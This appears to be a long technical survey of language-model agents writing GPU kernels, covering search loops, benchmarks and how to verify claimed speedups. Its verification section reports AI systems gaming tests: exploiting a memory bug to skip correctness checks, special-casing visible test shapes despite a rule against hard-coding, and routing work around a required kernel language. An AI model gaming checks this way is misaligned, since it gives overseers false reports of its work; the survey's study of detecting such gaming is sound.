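*One Search, Two Layers* (Srikanth, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Helion now uses CompileIQ. Most users will not run the lower-level search themselves. NVIDIA publishes files of settings it has already found, and Helion's autotuner tries them together with its own choices of tile size and memory access. The baseline is a set of about 27 kernels that Helion's developers had already tuned for particular GPUs such as the H100. The paper reports further improvements on these kernels, which must come from choices that Helion's earlier search did not cover.

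### Whether agents still need a compiler

Language-model agents can now write low-level code directly, so some engineers ask whether machine-learning compilers are still useful. Klaiber (2026), in *LLMs Will Not Replace AI Compilers. They Will Call Them*, argues that using a language model to do a compiler's work would be wasteful. An ordinary program can decide in milliseconds where to store data on a chip, while a language model would need billions of operations for each token and might still make a mistake. Klaiber expects agents to run compilers and tuners as tools, and to write new kernels and parts of compilers.

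In November 2026, TVM's developers made a different argument, quoted by Barber (2026) in *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, that without a shared compiler foundation, agents would have to rebuild the same tools for every kernel. Their tools check a kernel's memory accesses and the coordination between its parts. They have also formally defined their compiler's internal language in the proof language Lean, so that checking proofs about kernels takes little work. They accept that such a system may one day only analyse and verify programs, without compiling anything. Their kernel language, TIRx, already leaves more to programmers, letting them control memory and timing directly, because new chip features often appear before a compiler can use them well (Apache TVM, 2026).

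Sul and Ré (2026), in *Retire the Abstractions*, take the opposing view. They expect special languages for GPU kernels, including their own ThunderKittens, to become unnecessary, probably within a year. In 2025 they built a layer of reusable code to help them write megakernels, single kernels that do the work of many. In 2026 they wrote another megakernel with AI agents and deleted that layer. But the agents still needed expert instructions and could not write a megakernel from a single prompt. Sul and Ré also accept that teams writing custom kernels would lose the shared testing that a common library gets, and would each have to find their own bugs.

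Experiments so far give both sides some support. In the study by Costa and colleagues, the agent's code ran at between 0.83 and 3.34 times the speed of autotuned Triton across 22 kernels, so the ordinary compiler's code was still faster in some cases. A laboratory can run both and keep the faster version. The agent also replaced only the upper part of the compiler, because NVIDIA's assembler still had to process its PTX. The team relied on a large verification tool to check the PTX.

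The AI computing provider Together tested whether a compiler's internal representation of a program helps agents make the program faster. According to Barber, agents with the full source code spent about a fifth of their time working out what it did, but they produced faster programs than agents limited to the compiler's representation, which could not express some of the improvements.

These results concern how agents write and change code, which still needs tests. Sul and Ré kept their reference programs and error limits when they deleted the rest. The disagreement is mainly about whether a compiler should also make optimization choices for the agent. OpenAI has been removing some of these automatic choices from Triton because a small edit to a kernel could trigger a different compiler rule and change the kernel's speed unpredictably. One such rule merged a multiplication and the following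 addition into a single instruction, which also changed the rounding. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to remove the rule and write the merged instruction explicitly in the kernels that relied on it. Barber notes that other Triton users had to search their own code for kernels that the change affected.

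## How language models write faster kernels

Unlike a compiler's tuner, a language model can write new code that changes the algorithm, fuses operations that no compiler rule would fuse, or uses instructions that only the newest chips have. But its code is often wrong, or slower than the code it replaces, so engineers put the model in a loop where ordinary programs compile, test and time every attempt.

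### The working loop

A typical loop goes like this:

1. An engineer supplies reference code, usually a few lines of PyTorch that give the right answer slowly, and a list of the input sizes that matter.
2. A profiler, a program that records where time goes, runs the current best kernel and shows what is slowing it down.
3. The model reads the code and the profile and writes a candidate kernel.
4. A compiler translates the candidate. If this fails, the model reads the error message and tries again.
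5. A test program runs the candidate and the reference code on the same random inputs and compares the answers, allowing for small rounding differences.
6. A timer runs the candidate many times on the real chip.
7. If the candidate is correct and faster, it becomes the new best kernel. Otherwise the system discards it or files it with a note on what went wrong. The loop then starts again from the profiler.

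A kernel's measured speed can vary between runs because a GPU changes its clock speed as it runs and its cache may still hold data from the previous run. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 235 kernel problems that NVIDIA took from 124 AI models. The benchmark's timer locks the clock speed, clears the cache before every run and averages three sets of 50 runs.

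Full tests take a lot of GPU time, so teams limit them. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop at the Chinese company Baidu that tried each candidate kernel on two or three typical input sizes and ran only the best one on the full set. The team accepted a kernel only if it was faster over the whole set, because a change that helps one size often hurts another. It also kept a record of failed ideas so the agents would not repeat them.

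### One kernel from naive to fast

Suppose a kernel multiplies two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices of 16-bit numbers, as in the earlier example, and then adds a third matrix to the result. The multiplication takes an H100 at least 1.1 milliseconds. The following times assume that the chip always runs at its peak rates, so real kernels would take longer.

A naive kernel calculates each number in the result separately. For each one, it reads 32,768 bytes from main memory, which cover a whole row of the first matrix and a whole column of the second. The result contains 67 million numbers, so the kernel reads 2.2 trillion bytes, which takes about 660 milliseconds if the cache does not help.

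Tiling removes most of this traffic. To calculate a tile of 128 by 128 results together, the kernel first copies the parts of the two matrices it needs into fast memory beside the arithmetic units. It uses each copied number 128 times instead of once. The traffic falls to 17 billion bytes, which take 5.1 milliseconds to move.

Arithmetic is now the limit. The H100's ordinary units can do about 67 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, so they would need 16 milliseconds. Special instructions for the chip's tensor cores, which multiply small matrices directly, cut this to 1.1 milliseconds.

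Memory is then the limit again, at 5.1 milliseconds. Neighbouring tiles use many of the same numbers, so if the H100's 132 processing units work on a block of 11 by 12 tiles at the same time, they can share these numbers through the cache. Main memory then supplies only 1.5 billion bytes, which takes 0.45 milliseconds. The kernel can also load the next numbers while the tensor cores multiply the current ones, so loading adds almost nothing to the 1.1 milliseconds.

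A bad memory layout can undo these savings. Main memory delivers data in pieces of 32 bytes, or 16 neighbouring numbers. If a matrix is stored row by row and the kernel reads down a column, it may use one number from each piece and waste the other 15. If this happened with one of the two matrices, loading both would take 3.8 milliseconds instead of 0.45. Storing that matrix column by column avoids the waste.

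Finally, fusion means the addition takes almost no extra time. A separate kernel would take 0.12 milliseconds to add the third matrix, but a fused kernel can load that matrix during the multiplication. This saves about a tenth of the remaining time, whereas tiling eliminated more than 99% of the data movement. A kernel can therefore be hundreds of times as fast as naive code but only slightly faster than a good library.

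A different algorithm can reduce the amount of arithmetic. *D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Muon, an optimizer that repeats a calculation five times on each matrix of corrections. One of the paper's tasks uses matrices with 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns. The direct method multiplies the large matrix in every round, which takes 4.4 trillion operations per matrix. An expert's method does most of its calculations on 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, which takes about 3.4 trillion. Most of the products are also symmetric, so the kernel can calculate one half of each and copy it to the other half, which reduces the total to about 2.1 trillion.

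### KernelBench at release

Early models could do little of this. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) collected 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete models. It measured how often a language model's kernel was both correct and faster than PyTorch in its ordinary eager mode, which runs one operation at a time.

In February 2025, each language model had one attempt per task on an NVIDIA L40S GPU. DeepSeek-R1 did best, succeeding on 49 of the 250 tasks (12% of the single operations, 36% of the sequences and 2% of the complete models). OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on nine. Many kernels did not compile or gave wrong answers, and Ouyang and colleagues found none that used tensor cores successfully. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* later tightened the tests because some kernels had passed without doing the required work.

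The successes came mostly from fusion and better use of memory. A fused kernel for GELU, a common function in neural networks, ran 2.9 times as fast as PyTorch, and keeping data in fast memory made a similarity calculation 2.8 times as fast. The largest speedup was 13-fold, for multiplying a matrix by one that is zero except on its diagonal. The model's kernel scaled each row instead of loading all the zeros, as PyTorch did.

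### Ways to run the search

The simplest method is to let one model revise one kernel. With ten rounds of feedback from compiler errors, test results and profiles, DeepSeek-R1's success rate on KernelBench rose from 12% to 43% on single operations and from 36% to 72% on sequences of operations, but only from 2% to 18% on complete models.

Another method is to make many independent attempts and keep the best. DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model, solved 4% of the sequences with one attempt and 37% with 100. But for 34 kinds of convolution, an operation common in image models, all 100 attempts were wrong. When each method could use ten model calls, revision did better than independent attempts in five of six comparisons.

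A search that always revises the fastest kernel can get stuck on a design that small edits cannot improve much further. Evolutionary systems such as AlphaEvolve therefore keep an archive of earlier programs and sometimes build on a slower one. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang et al., 2026) describes an Amazon system of this kind. For each problem, a controlling agent reads the archive of correct kernels, picks one and tells another agent to try a single change. Both agents use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

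In one search, for a model layer that uses 4-bit numbers, the kernel had reached 9.7 times the baseline's speed when the controller asked for a completely new attention routine. The first version with this routine ran at 1.5 times the baseline's speed, because it needed more of the chip's fastest storage than was available. The next agent fixed most of the problem and reached 7.1 times. A third agent moved the routine into the best kernel at that point and raised its speed from 12.9 to 14.0 times the baseline. The fastest kernel in the search descended from the slow version and reached 27.4 times, about 10% faster than the best kernel that did not descend from it, which reached 24.9.

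Agents can also work in parallel. In Cursor's project with NVIDIA, a planning agent divided the 235 SOL-ExecBench problems among many workers and reassigned them as results came in. Amazon ran more than a thousand agents at once, but they spent much of their time waiting for GPUs. Each agent reserved a GPU while a CPU was still compiling its code, so the GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time. Compiling the code before reserving a GPU, along with several other fixes, let the same GPUs test 3.6 times as many kernels per hour.

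The number of tests also explains why Amazon's controlling agent appeared to beat a fixed search formula. When both ran for 24 hours, the agent found a better kernel on 35 of 38 problems, but it had made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. When both made the same number of attempts, it won on only 15 problems, so it was no better at choosing what to try.

The last method is to train the model itself by reinforcement learning, scoring each kernel it writes on correctness and speed. Kevin-32B was trained this way on series of revisions, with no reward for kernels that called PyTorch to do the work. Kernel-Smith and CUDA Agent, both from 2026, are also specialised kernel-writing models, and Kernel-Smith is trained for use in evolutionary search. Developers have tested most such models on KernelBench. According to Qu and colleagues, the best results on Blackwell, the generation of NVIDIA chips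 after the H100, have come from general models used in a well-designed search.

### The SOL-ExecBench record

SOL-ExecBench runs kernels on the B200, a Blackwell GPU. Its 235 problems comprise 94 single operations, 82 fused blocks, 33 kernels that use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, and 26 inference kernels from the FlashInfer library's benchmark. The baseline is much stronger than KernelBench's because NVIDIA had AI agents optimize the PyTorch code first. NVIDIA has published the baseline's running times but not its code.

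"SOL" stands for speed of light, NVIDIA's name for the hardware limit. A tool called SOLAR calculates the roofline of each problem, assuming that a kernel can fuse all its operations. For one matrix multiplication followed by an addition, it gives 0.06 milliseconds. If T_b is the baseline's time, T_SOL the limit and T_k the new kernel's time, the kernel's score is

S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))

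A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50, a kernel that takes 60 scores 50/(10 + 50), or 0.83.

Three teams' results show how quickly the record rose in 2026:

| Date | System | Problems | Average speedup over NVIDIA's baseline | Problems faster than the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Cursor and NVIDIA | 235 | 1.38 | 63% |
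| May | WarpSpeed | 235 | 2.24 | 90% |
| November | CompoundingKernel | 209 | 4.40 | 99% |

Cursor's agents worked for three weeks on 27 B200s. They more than doubled the speed on 45 problems, but the median score was only 0.56. Lin and colleagues thought more GPUs would have allowed a deeper search. doubleAI's *WarpSpeed approaches Speed of Light on Blackwell* (2026) reports that the WarpSpeed system needed only one day. Its best low-precision kernel performed 4-bit attention 14.9 times as fast as the baseline, close to the hardware limit.

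CompoundingKernel's agents started from the PyTorch definitions, without example kernels or official scores. On November 11 the system led the three public rankings that Amazon had entered. Its median speedup was 3.78x, and its kernels for 39 problems ran at least ten times as fast as the baseline.

### Whether the averages are comparable

The 1.38 and the 4.40 are both geometric means, which limit the effect of a single very large speedup. CompoundingKernel made one problem 1,062 times as fast, which would add about 5 to a plain average over 209 problems but raises the geometric mean only from 4.29 to 4.40. If doubleAI's 2.24 is a plain average, WarpSpeed's geometric mean must be lower, and the later improvement was larger than it seems.

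The 4.40 average excludes the 26 FlashInfer problems, whose results Amazon did not publish on the official rankings. Including them raises the average to 4.47, but Amazon timed those kernels on its own machines. If none of the 26 had become faster, the average over all 235 problems would still be 3.7.

Timing is harder to compare. Amazon's B200s run at a higher clock speed than the official machine, and on them the same 235 kernels average 5.30 instead of 4.47. NVIDIA also changed the timer between March and May to catch work that kernels had kept out of the measured time. doubleAI blames such tricks for Cursor's largest leads over its own kernels. NVIDIA may replace the baseline with faster code over time. If it did so between these results, the later speedups would understate the progress.

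None of these differences is large enough to explain the rise from 1.38 to 4.40. But the three teams also used different models and amounts of compute, so the rise does not measure the progress of any single model or method.

A different baseline would also change the figure. On Amazon's machines, CompoundingKernel's kernels were 11.2 times as fast as code from PyTorch's standard compiler, because that compiler's code is about half as fast as NVIDIA's baseline. The gain would be much smaller against hand-tuned libraries, so Amazon expects smaller gains in a complete serving program, where it has not yet tested its kernels.

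### How much room is left

According to the benchmark's official figures, a perfect kernel would run about 10 times as fast as the baseline on single operations and fused blocks, and 38 times as fast on low-precision kernels. CompoundingKernel averages 4.0, 3.6 and 9.2 times the baseline speed on these three groups, so a perfect kernel would still be roughly 2.5 to 4 times as fast as its kernels.

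The scores don't reflect this. CompoundingKernel's highest score, 0.91, is for the low-precision kernels, which are the furthest from their limit. If the baseline takes 38 microseconds and the limit is 1, a kernel that takes 4 scores 0.92, although it could in theory be four times as fast. Amazon had its agents maximize speedup instead of the score for most of the search because the score barely changes near the top.

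The hardware limits may be impossible to reach. *SOLAR* (2026) puts the gap between ordinary PyTorch and the hardware limit at 4.3 times for KernelBench's single operations and 54.6 times for its complete models. For the second figure, *SOLAR* assumes that a kernel can pass data from one operation to the next without going through main memory, but real chips often have too little fast memory for that.

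A better algorithm can also beat the calculated limit, because SOLAR bases that limit on the operations in the reference code. The improved Muon method needs fewer operations. Some kernels that AI agents wrote for D2K-Bench's Muon task ran faster than the limit, which produced scores above 1 and negative scores.

### Kernels for several GPUs

SOL-ExecBench tests one GPU at a time, but large experiments need many. Together AI's *ParallelKernelBench* (2026) has 87 problems in which several GPUs must exchange data. Models had to replace a baseline written in PyTorch with NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, with a kernel that moves data directly over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in one machine.

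In June 2026 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 28 problems in one attempt, and 22 of its solutions were faster than the baseline. With three attempts it solved 36. It solved 8 of the 12 problems in which GPUs divide a long text between them, but only 2 of the 17 in which they divide a model's matrices, a common way to train models that are too large for one GPU.

Most of the stronger models' failed kernels compiled but gave wrong answers or left GPUs waiting for each other forever. The models could write the code but made mistakes about which GPU held which data and in what order the GPUs had to communicate. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro could test and revise its kernels, its correct solutions rose from 24 to 35, but it stopped improving after about 20 steps.

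A correct kernel could still be valuable. One that combined matrix multiplication with communication ran in 88 microseconds, compared with 321 for the baseline, although its roofline was 5 microseconds. Gemini also wrote a faster kernel for a step in NVIDIA's reinforcement learning software. That step had no optimized public version.

Most of these results come from single attempts by models that have since been replaced. They suggest that in mid-2026 communication was much harder for models than single-GPU work, but they do not show what a search as large as Amazon's could achieve.

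### What human guidance adds

The kernel-writing contest at the MLSys 2026 conference allowed both expert-guided and fully automatic entries. Baidu built both kinds for five operations and timed them on B200 GPUs against the FlashInfer kernels the organizers supplied.

| Operation | Speedup with expert guidance | Speedup when fully automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 29.68 | 14.54 |
| Choosing tokens for sparse attention | 18.05 | 3.81 |
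| Gated DeltaNet, processing a prompt | 13.70 | 1.03 |
| Mixture-of-experts layer | 1.62 | 0.27 |
| Gated DeltaNet, generating text | 1.12 | 0.83 |

Sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens, Gated DeltaNet is an alternative to ordinary attention, and a mixture-of-experts layer sends each token through only a few of its parts. For the guided kernels, human experts chose reference code, suggested directions and switched models when the agents got stuck. These kernels were faster than the automatic ones in every comparison, and two of the automatic kernels were slower than the baseline.

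The comparison put the automatic system at a disadvantage because it tested only 10 to 40 versions of each kernel. The speedups depend heavily on the baseline. Baidu's guided Gated DeltaNet kernel for processing prompts ran 21,078 times as fast as the PyTorch reference, but 13.7 times as fast as FlashInfer's version.

A University of Washington team placed higher without guidance. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, report that the team's fully automatic entry for Gated DeltaNet came first among automatic entries, while its guided entry came second among guided ones. The organizers judged the two categories separately, so these places do not show which kernels were faster. No human wrote kernel code for either entry. The agents wrote each kernel in Triton to get it correct, translated it into CUDA, NVIDIA's lower-level GPU language,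 and then used profiles to speed it up.

D2K-Bench measures the value of guidance more directly. Five models attempted 26 tasks on B200s, with and without an expert's explanation of the algorithm, data movement and low-level techniques. Speedup was measured against the first correct kernel that Anthropic's Fable 5 wrote without help. For the three models that solved every task both with and without guidance, guidance raised the average speedup from 1.69x to 2.49x.

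Guidance helped the strongest of these three models the least. It made Claude Opus 4.8's kernels 67% faster and those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 53% faster, but those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only 24% faster. Even without guidance, GPT-6 Astra averaged 2.68, compared with 2.33 for the experts' own kernels. The experts' kernels came from general libraries, so part of the model's lead probably came from tailoring its code to the input sizes in the test.

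General advice may help less than a specific design. When Amazon required its agents to consult reference documents that had been optional, the final kernels were about 2% slower on average, so the documents gave no measurable benefit.

### What remains hard

On a single GPU, CompoundingKernel was furthest from the hardware limit on plain matrix multiplication and complete model layers. Experiments spend much of their time on matrix multiplication, so this limits how much they benefit. PyTorch already uses NVIDIA's libraries for matrix multiplication, which makes the baseline hard to beat. Of the 209 problems, 21 had speedups below 1.5 times, and two kernels were slower than the baseline. The slower of these ran at 0.3 times the baseline's speed, after reviewers rejected a version that relied on a library.

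Kernels that must handle many input sizes are also hard. In Baidu's Gated DeltaNet kernel for generating text, no single routine was fastest at every batch size, so the final version switches between four. Like tuned compiler settings, such kernels may not suit an ablation that changes a layer's width.

There is also less evidence for training than for inference. Only 46 of SOL-ExecBench's 235 problems are backward passes, although the backward pass accounts for about two thirds of the arithmetic in training.

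The fastest kernels are hard for people to read. The kernels in CompoundingKernel have a median length of about 7,000 lines, and its agents write them faster than anyone could check them by hand.

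## Checking that a speedup is real

An automated search keeps whichever kernel scores best, even if its score comes from a fault in the test. The more kernels it tries, the more likely it is to find such a fault. Before a research group relies on a speedup, it needs to know that the kernel gives correct answers on varied inputs, that the timing is fair, that the kernel is also fast on shapes the search did not use, and that the whole job runs faster.

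### Right answers on varied inputs

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to turn PyTorch code into CUDA kernels. Sakana claimed the kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, but outsiders could not confirm the speedups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that the system had found a memory exploit in the test code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. Sakana apologized and said it would revise its results.

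Later that year, Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana ran a newer system on 200 KernelBench tasks (*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, 2025). The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they left out tasks with known flaws. Some kernels had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. The team then built a new benchmark that tests each kernel with several starting states and input sizes.

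*Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes one way a memory fault can arise. METR noticed a kernel that was far too fast. METR believes that when the kernel asked for empty memory for its answer, PyTorch supplied a block that still contained the reference code's correct answer, so the kernel could pass the correctness check without calculating anything.

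METR also found weak tasks in KernelBench. The benchmark accepted a kernel if its output was within 0.01 of the reference output. In some tasks every correct output lay between −0.01 and 0.01, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass. In others the output hardly depended on the input. For example, softmax turns a list of n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1. Their average is always 1/n, so a kernel asked for the average can return 1/n without reading the list. METR removed 45 of the 250 tasks and repaired some others. On the revised benchmark, the best kernels from all the models it tried still averaged twice PyTorch's speed, so some of the gains were real.

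A test on a single input size can also miss ordinary bugs. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted typical language-model mistakes in nine kernels and tested them, along with 15 correct kernels, on varied random inputs. The reference code used 64-bit numbers, which made its rounding errors tiny, and each operation and number format had its own tolerance. The test caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. Because Sarkar chose the bugs, we can't infer from this result how many real mistakes such a test would miss.

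Tests that compare a fast kernel with the reference code need a tolerance because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Small differences are therefore normal, and a bug that causes similarly small differences can go unnoticed.

Triton's *Floating-Point Sanitizer (FpSan)* describes a tool for the kernel language Triton that converts floating-point numbers to integers and does the arithmetic on those, wrapping around at a fixed limit like a clock. Integer addition, unlike floating-point addition, gives the same result in any order. A fast kernel and a simple reference kernel run this way should therefore agree exactly when they do the same calculation, and will usually disagree if one of them reads a wrong number or skips a term.

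FpSan cannot detect bad rounding or infinities in a kernel, so engineers still need ordinary tolerance tests. It can also raise false alarms because it does not preserve some mathematical identities, such as (√x)² = x. OpenAI uses FpSan to help check production kernels that its GPT-5.6 Sol model wrote, according to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026).

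### Fair timing

The CPU does not wait for the GPU to finish a kernel, so a badly written timer can stop too early. A GPU can also take instructions from several queues, called streams. If the timer measures one stream and the kernel runs work in another, the measured time leaves that work out. METR discarded 17 model-written solutions that used streams because it could not time them reliably.

Very short tasks are hard to time. One of KernelBench's original tasks took 0.013 milliseconds, so the delay in starting the kernel could account for much of the measured time. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab later enlarged the task to take 6.97 milliseconds.

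Repeating the measurement reduces noise, but a search that picks the fastest of many kernels also tends to pick a lucky measurement. If 100 kernels are equally fast and each timing is typically off by 1%, the one selected will look about 2.5% faster than it is. Engineers can remove this bias by timing the selected kernel again and ignoring the measurements used to select it.

The roofline helps catch impossible results. In the earlier example, an H100 needed at least 1.8 milliseconds to add two long lists. If a kernel appears to do it in 0.5 milliseconds, either the timing is wrong or the kernel has skipped some of the data. A better algorithm can beat the calculated limit, as with Muon, but then someone should be able to explain how. Databricks' *Achieving extreme efficiency through specialized GPU kernel generation* warns that surprisingly fast results often come from measurement bugs,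 such as work left over from an earlier run or a comparison in which the two sides did different things.

### Speed on shapes not used in the search

A kernel can pass both of these checks and still be fast only on the inputs used to select it. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, gave Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks on an Apple M1 Pro chip. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, a model revised the best kernel so far. The search kept the new version only if it scored better on a few visible configurations, such as particular input sizes. Gallego then ran the final kernel on a held-out configuration, which the search had never measured.

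The searches produced 53 kernels that were at least 5% faster than the starting code on the visible configurations. On the held-out ones, 16 of them (30%) gave wrong answers or gained less than 5%. Five of these cases show what went wrong:

| Task | Model | Speedup in the search | Speedup on the held-out configuration | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck, a step in cryptographic proofs | Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 | Fast code only for the visible setting |
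| 3D Fourier transform | GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 | A slow method for unfamiliar sizes |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method | Opus 4.7 | 10.6 | Wrong answers | Code written for three particular sizes |
| Carry-less multiplication | Opus 4.7 | 2.10 | 0.34 | Too little of the chip's fastest storage |
| Goldilocks number transform | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.40 | 1.01 | Memory bandwidth already at its limit |

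The models cheated without being asked to. The instructions for the sumcheck task forbade hard-coding particular settings. The winning kernel met this rule by reading the setting while it ran, but it used its fast code only if the setting matched the one in the test.

In Gallego's audit, nine of the 16 kernels were tuned to the visible configurations in ways that hurt performance on others, two gave wrong answers, and three used methods that suited only the visible data or sizes. The other two were harmless, because the hardware could not run the held-out configuration any faster.

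The 30% figure also leaves out some specially tuned kernels. The instructions for three tasks accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and in four cases the models wrote special code for it and passed. When Gallego removed this information and repeated the searches, the special code disappeared, and one kernel's held-out speedup fell from 2.31 to 0.68. Subtracting the two harmless failures and adding these four cases gives 18 of 53, or 34%.

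Gallego used one type of chip and ran each search only once, so the exact rate may not apply elsewhere. But the problem matters for ablations that change a layer's width, and held-out shapes like those in the AlphaEvolve project help to catch it. The test has to measure speed as well as correctness, because eight of Gallego's nine specially tuned kernels gave correct answers on the held-out configuration but ran slower than the original code.

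### The effect on the whole workload

*LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written kernel for one layer of an image model that was much faster than the original in a standalone test but made the complete model slower. The new kernel's way of reading memory helped in the standalone test, where the layer had to load its input from main memory. It no longer helped in the complete model, where the input was still in the cache because the previous layer had just produced it. Clearing the cache before each run, as SOL-ExecBench does, can therefore favour a kernel that slows the complete model.

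The team found two other ways for a kernel to fail inside a model. A kernel that reads slightly past the end of its data may cause no visible error in a small test but crash the full model, where memory is arranged differently. And an attention kernel written for processing prompts may never run while the model generates an answer one token at a time.

The LLM4LLM system tests each promising kernel in the real model and keeps it only if the model's answers remain correct and the total running time falls by a set minimum. Across ten language models, this made inference a geometric mean of 3.91 times as fast on NVIDIA's A100 and 6.98 times as fast on the H100. The baseline was PyTorch's ordinary eager mode, which is especially slow for some of these models. The four standard transformer models averaged only 2.2 times as fast on the A100 and 2.5 times as fast on the H100. Expert-written attention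 kernels were still faster for some workloads. The tests covered only inference on one GPU, so they do not show how the method would perform in training.

OpenAI reports that kernel work by GPT-5.6 Sol cut the cost of serving its models by 20%, and says it checks changes on the whole system, not only in isolated benchmarks. If cost is proportional to chip time, the same chips could serve 25% more traffic.

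### Tests from production

Most benchmarks give every task equal weight. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Atrex-Bench, which Alibaba built from recordings of its own inference systems. It covers 30 operations and 440 input shapes, and weights each operation by its share of GPU time. Five operations have 64% of the weight, and attention alone has 36%.

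Six AI agents wrote kernels for all 440 shapes. GPT-5.5 did best, reaching 10.7% of the roofline on average, with an operation counted as zero if none of its kernels were correct. Claude Opus 4.7 was correct slightly more often (92.0% versus 91.1%) but reached only 5.9% of the roofline, because its kernels were very slow on the operations that need the most arithmetic.

On a typical operation, GPT-5.5's correct kernels ran 3.06 times as fast as code from PyTorch's standard compiler, but only 0.85 times as fast as the kernels Alibaba already used. Switching to the new kernels would therefore slow Alibaba down, even though a claim of a threefold speedup would be true. The new kernels also reached 12.9% of the roofline on a typical operation, which suggests that Alibaba's kernels reached only about 15%.

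Some agents passed tests without writing the required kernels in FlyDSL, a kernel language that barely appears in the models' training data. Qwen3.7-Max's code gave correct answers for 84.8% of the shapes but spent only 43.8% of its running time in FlyDSL kernels. It spent much of the rest in existing PyTorch and vendor code.

The unfamiliar language and the chip, an unnamed non-NVIDIA accelerator, made the test harder. The agents also lacked the expert notes and special search tools that kernel-writing systems often have. When Alibaba added these in a small case study, one model's score rose from 28% to 42% of the roofline, and its kernels outperformed the production versions of two attention operations. The 10.7% therefore applies to general coding agents in mid-2026, and better search can improve on it.

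### Small errors in long training runs

A kernel that passes a tolerance test may still damage training, because the test limits the size of an error in one call but not its direction. Suppose a kernel makes an error of the same size in each of 100,000 training steps. If the errors point in random directions, most cancel and the total is about 316 (the square root of 100,000) times one step's error, but if they all point the same way, the total is 100,000 times as large as one step's error. Later steps can correct some of the damage, but they use the same faulty kernel.

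An absolute tolerance can also be far too loose for training. Corrections to a model's parameters are often much smaller than KernelBench's original tolerance of 0.01, so a backward-pass kernel that returned only zeros could pass the test, even though the parameters that depend on it would not be trained. The numbers inside a model can grow during training until they exceed the range tested. One common 16-bit format cannot represent numbers above 65,504, so a kernel that worked at the start may later produce infinities.

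Tests can also miss rare faults, such as a race condition, where the answer depends on which of the GPU's parallel threads finishes first. If a race condition spoils one kernel call in a million, 100 test calls have about a 0.01% chance of revealing it. A training run that calls the kernel 100 times per step for 100,000 steps makes ten million calls and would hit the fault about ten times.

METR notes that engineers judge real kernels by training stability and the finished model's performance as well as by tolerance tests. A research group can train two small models on the same data from the same starting parameters, one with the old kernel and one with the new, and compare how they improve. It can also test the new kernel on inputs saved late in a real run. Even changes that look harmless need these checks, because the Google model lost accuracy after four changes of tile size. Lower numerical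 precision needs them too.

### Human sign-off

A person usually decides whether to use a new kernel. But as Gallego points out in an earlier paper, *Metal-Sci* (2026), someone who merges an agent's code may see only the score from the search. For the faulty sampling kernel, that score was a 10.6x speedup, with every visible test passed.

Reading the code catches only some false speedups. A simple text search can find code that checks for particular input sizes, but the carry-less multiplication kernel that ran at 0.34 times its original speed contained no such check. Language models can also help review code, but when Lange and colleagues had models judge whether kernels contained numerical errors, the models were right 73% of the time. The team used these judgments to choose kernels, which it then tested on a GPU.

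The reviewer therefore needs results from tests that the agent could not see or change, and should check the largest speedups most carefully. This takes time. Databricks found that its kernel-writing system could progress only as fast as engineers could check its drafts.

### A checklist for speedup claims

- Is the baseline the code you would otherwise run, on the same chip and at the same precision?
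- Did the test use varied inputs and a more precise reference, with a tolerance small enough for the numbers involved?
- Did someone time the winning kernel again after the search, and is its time possible under the roofline?
- Is it still correct and fast on shapes that the search never used?
- Does the average include the tasks on which the system failed?
- How much faster is the whole job, including any work the kernel leaves to other code?
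- If the kernel is for training, did a model trained with it turn out as well as one trained with the old kernel?
- Has anyone outside the team reproduced the result?

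## Searching for training recipes that use fewer bits

Storing numbers in fewer bits speeds up arithmetic and reduces the amount of data to move, but it slightly changes the answers at every training step, whereas a faster kernel is supposed to give the same answers as the old one. Researchers have to decide where a model can tolerate these changes, and they call the full set of choices a recipe.

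### How a chip stores a number

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit stores the sign, some store the exponent, and the rest, called the mantissa, store the digits. The exponent sets the number's scale, so more exponent bits give a wider range. More mantissa bits leave smaller gaps between neighbouring numbers. The chip rounds any value that falls in a gap.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest number | Gap just above 1 |
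|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 1/1,024 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1/128 |
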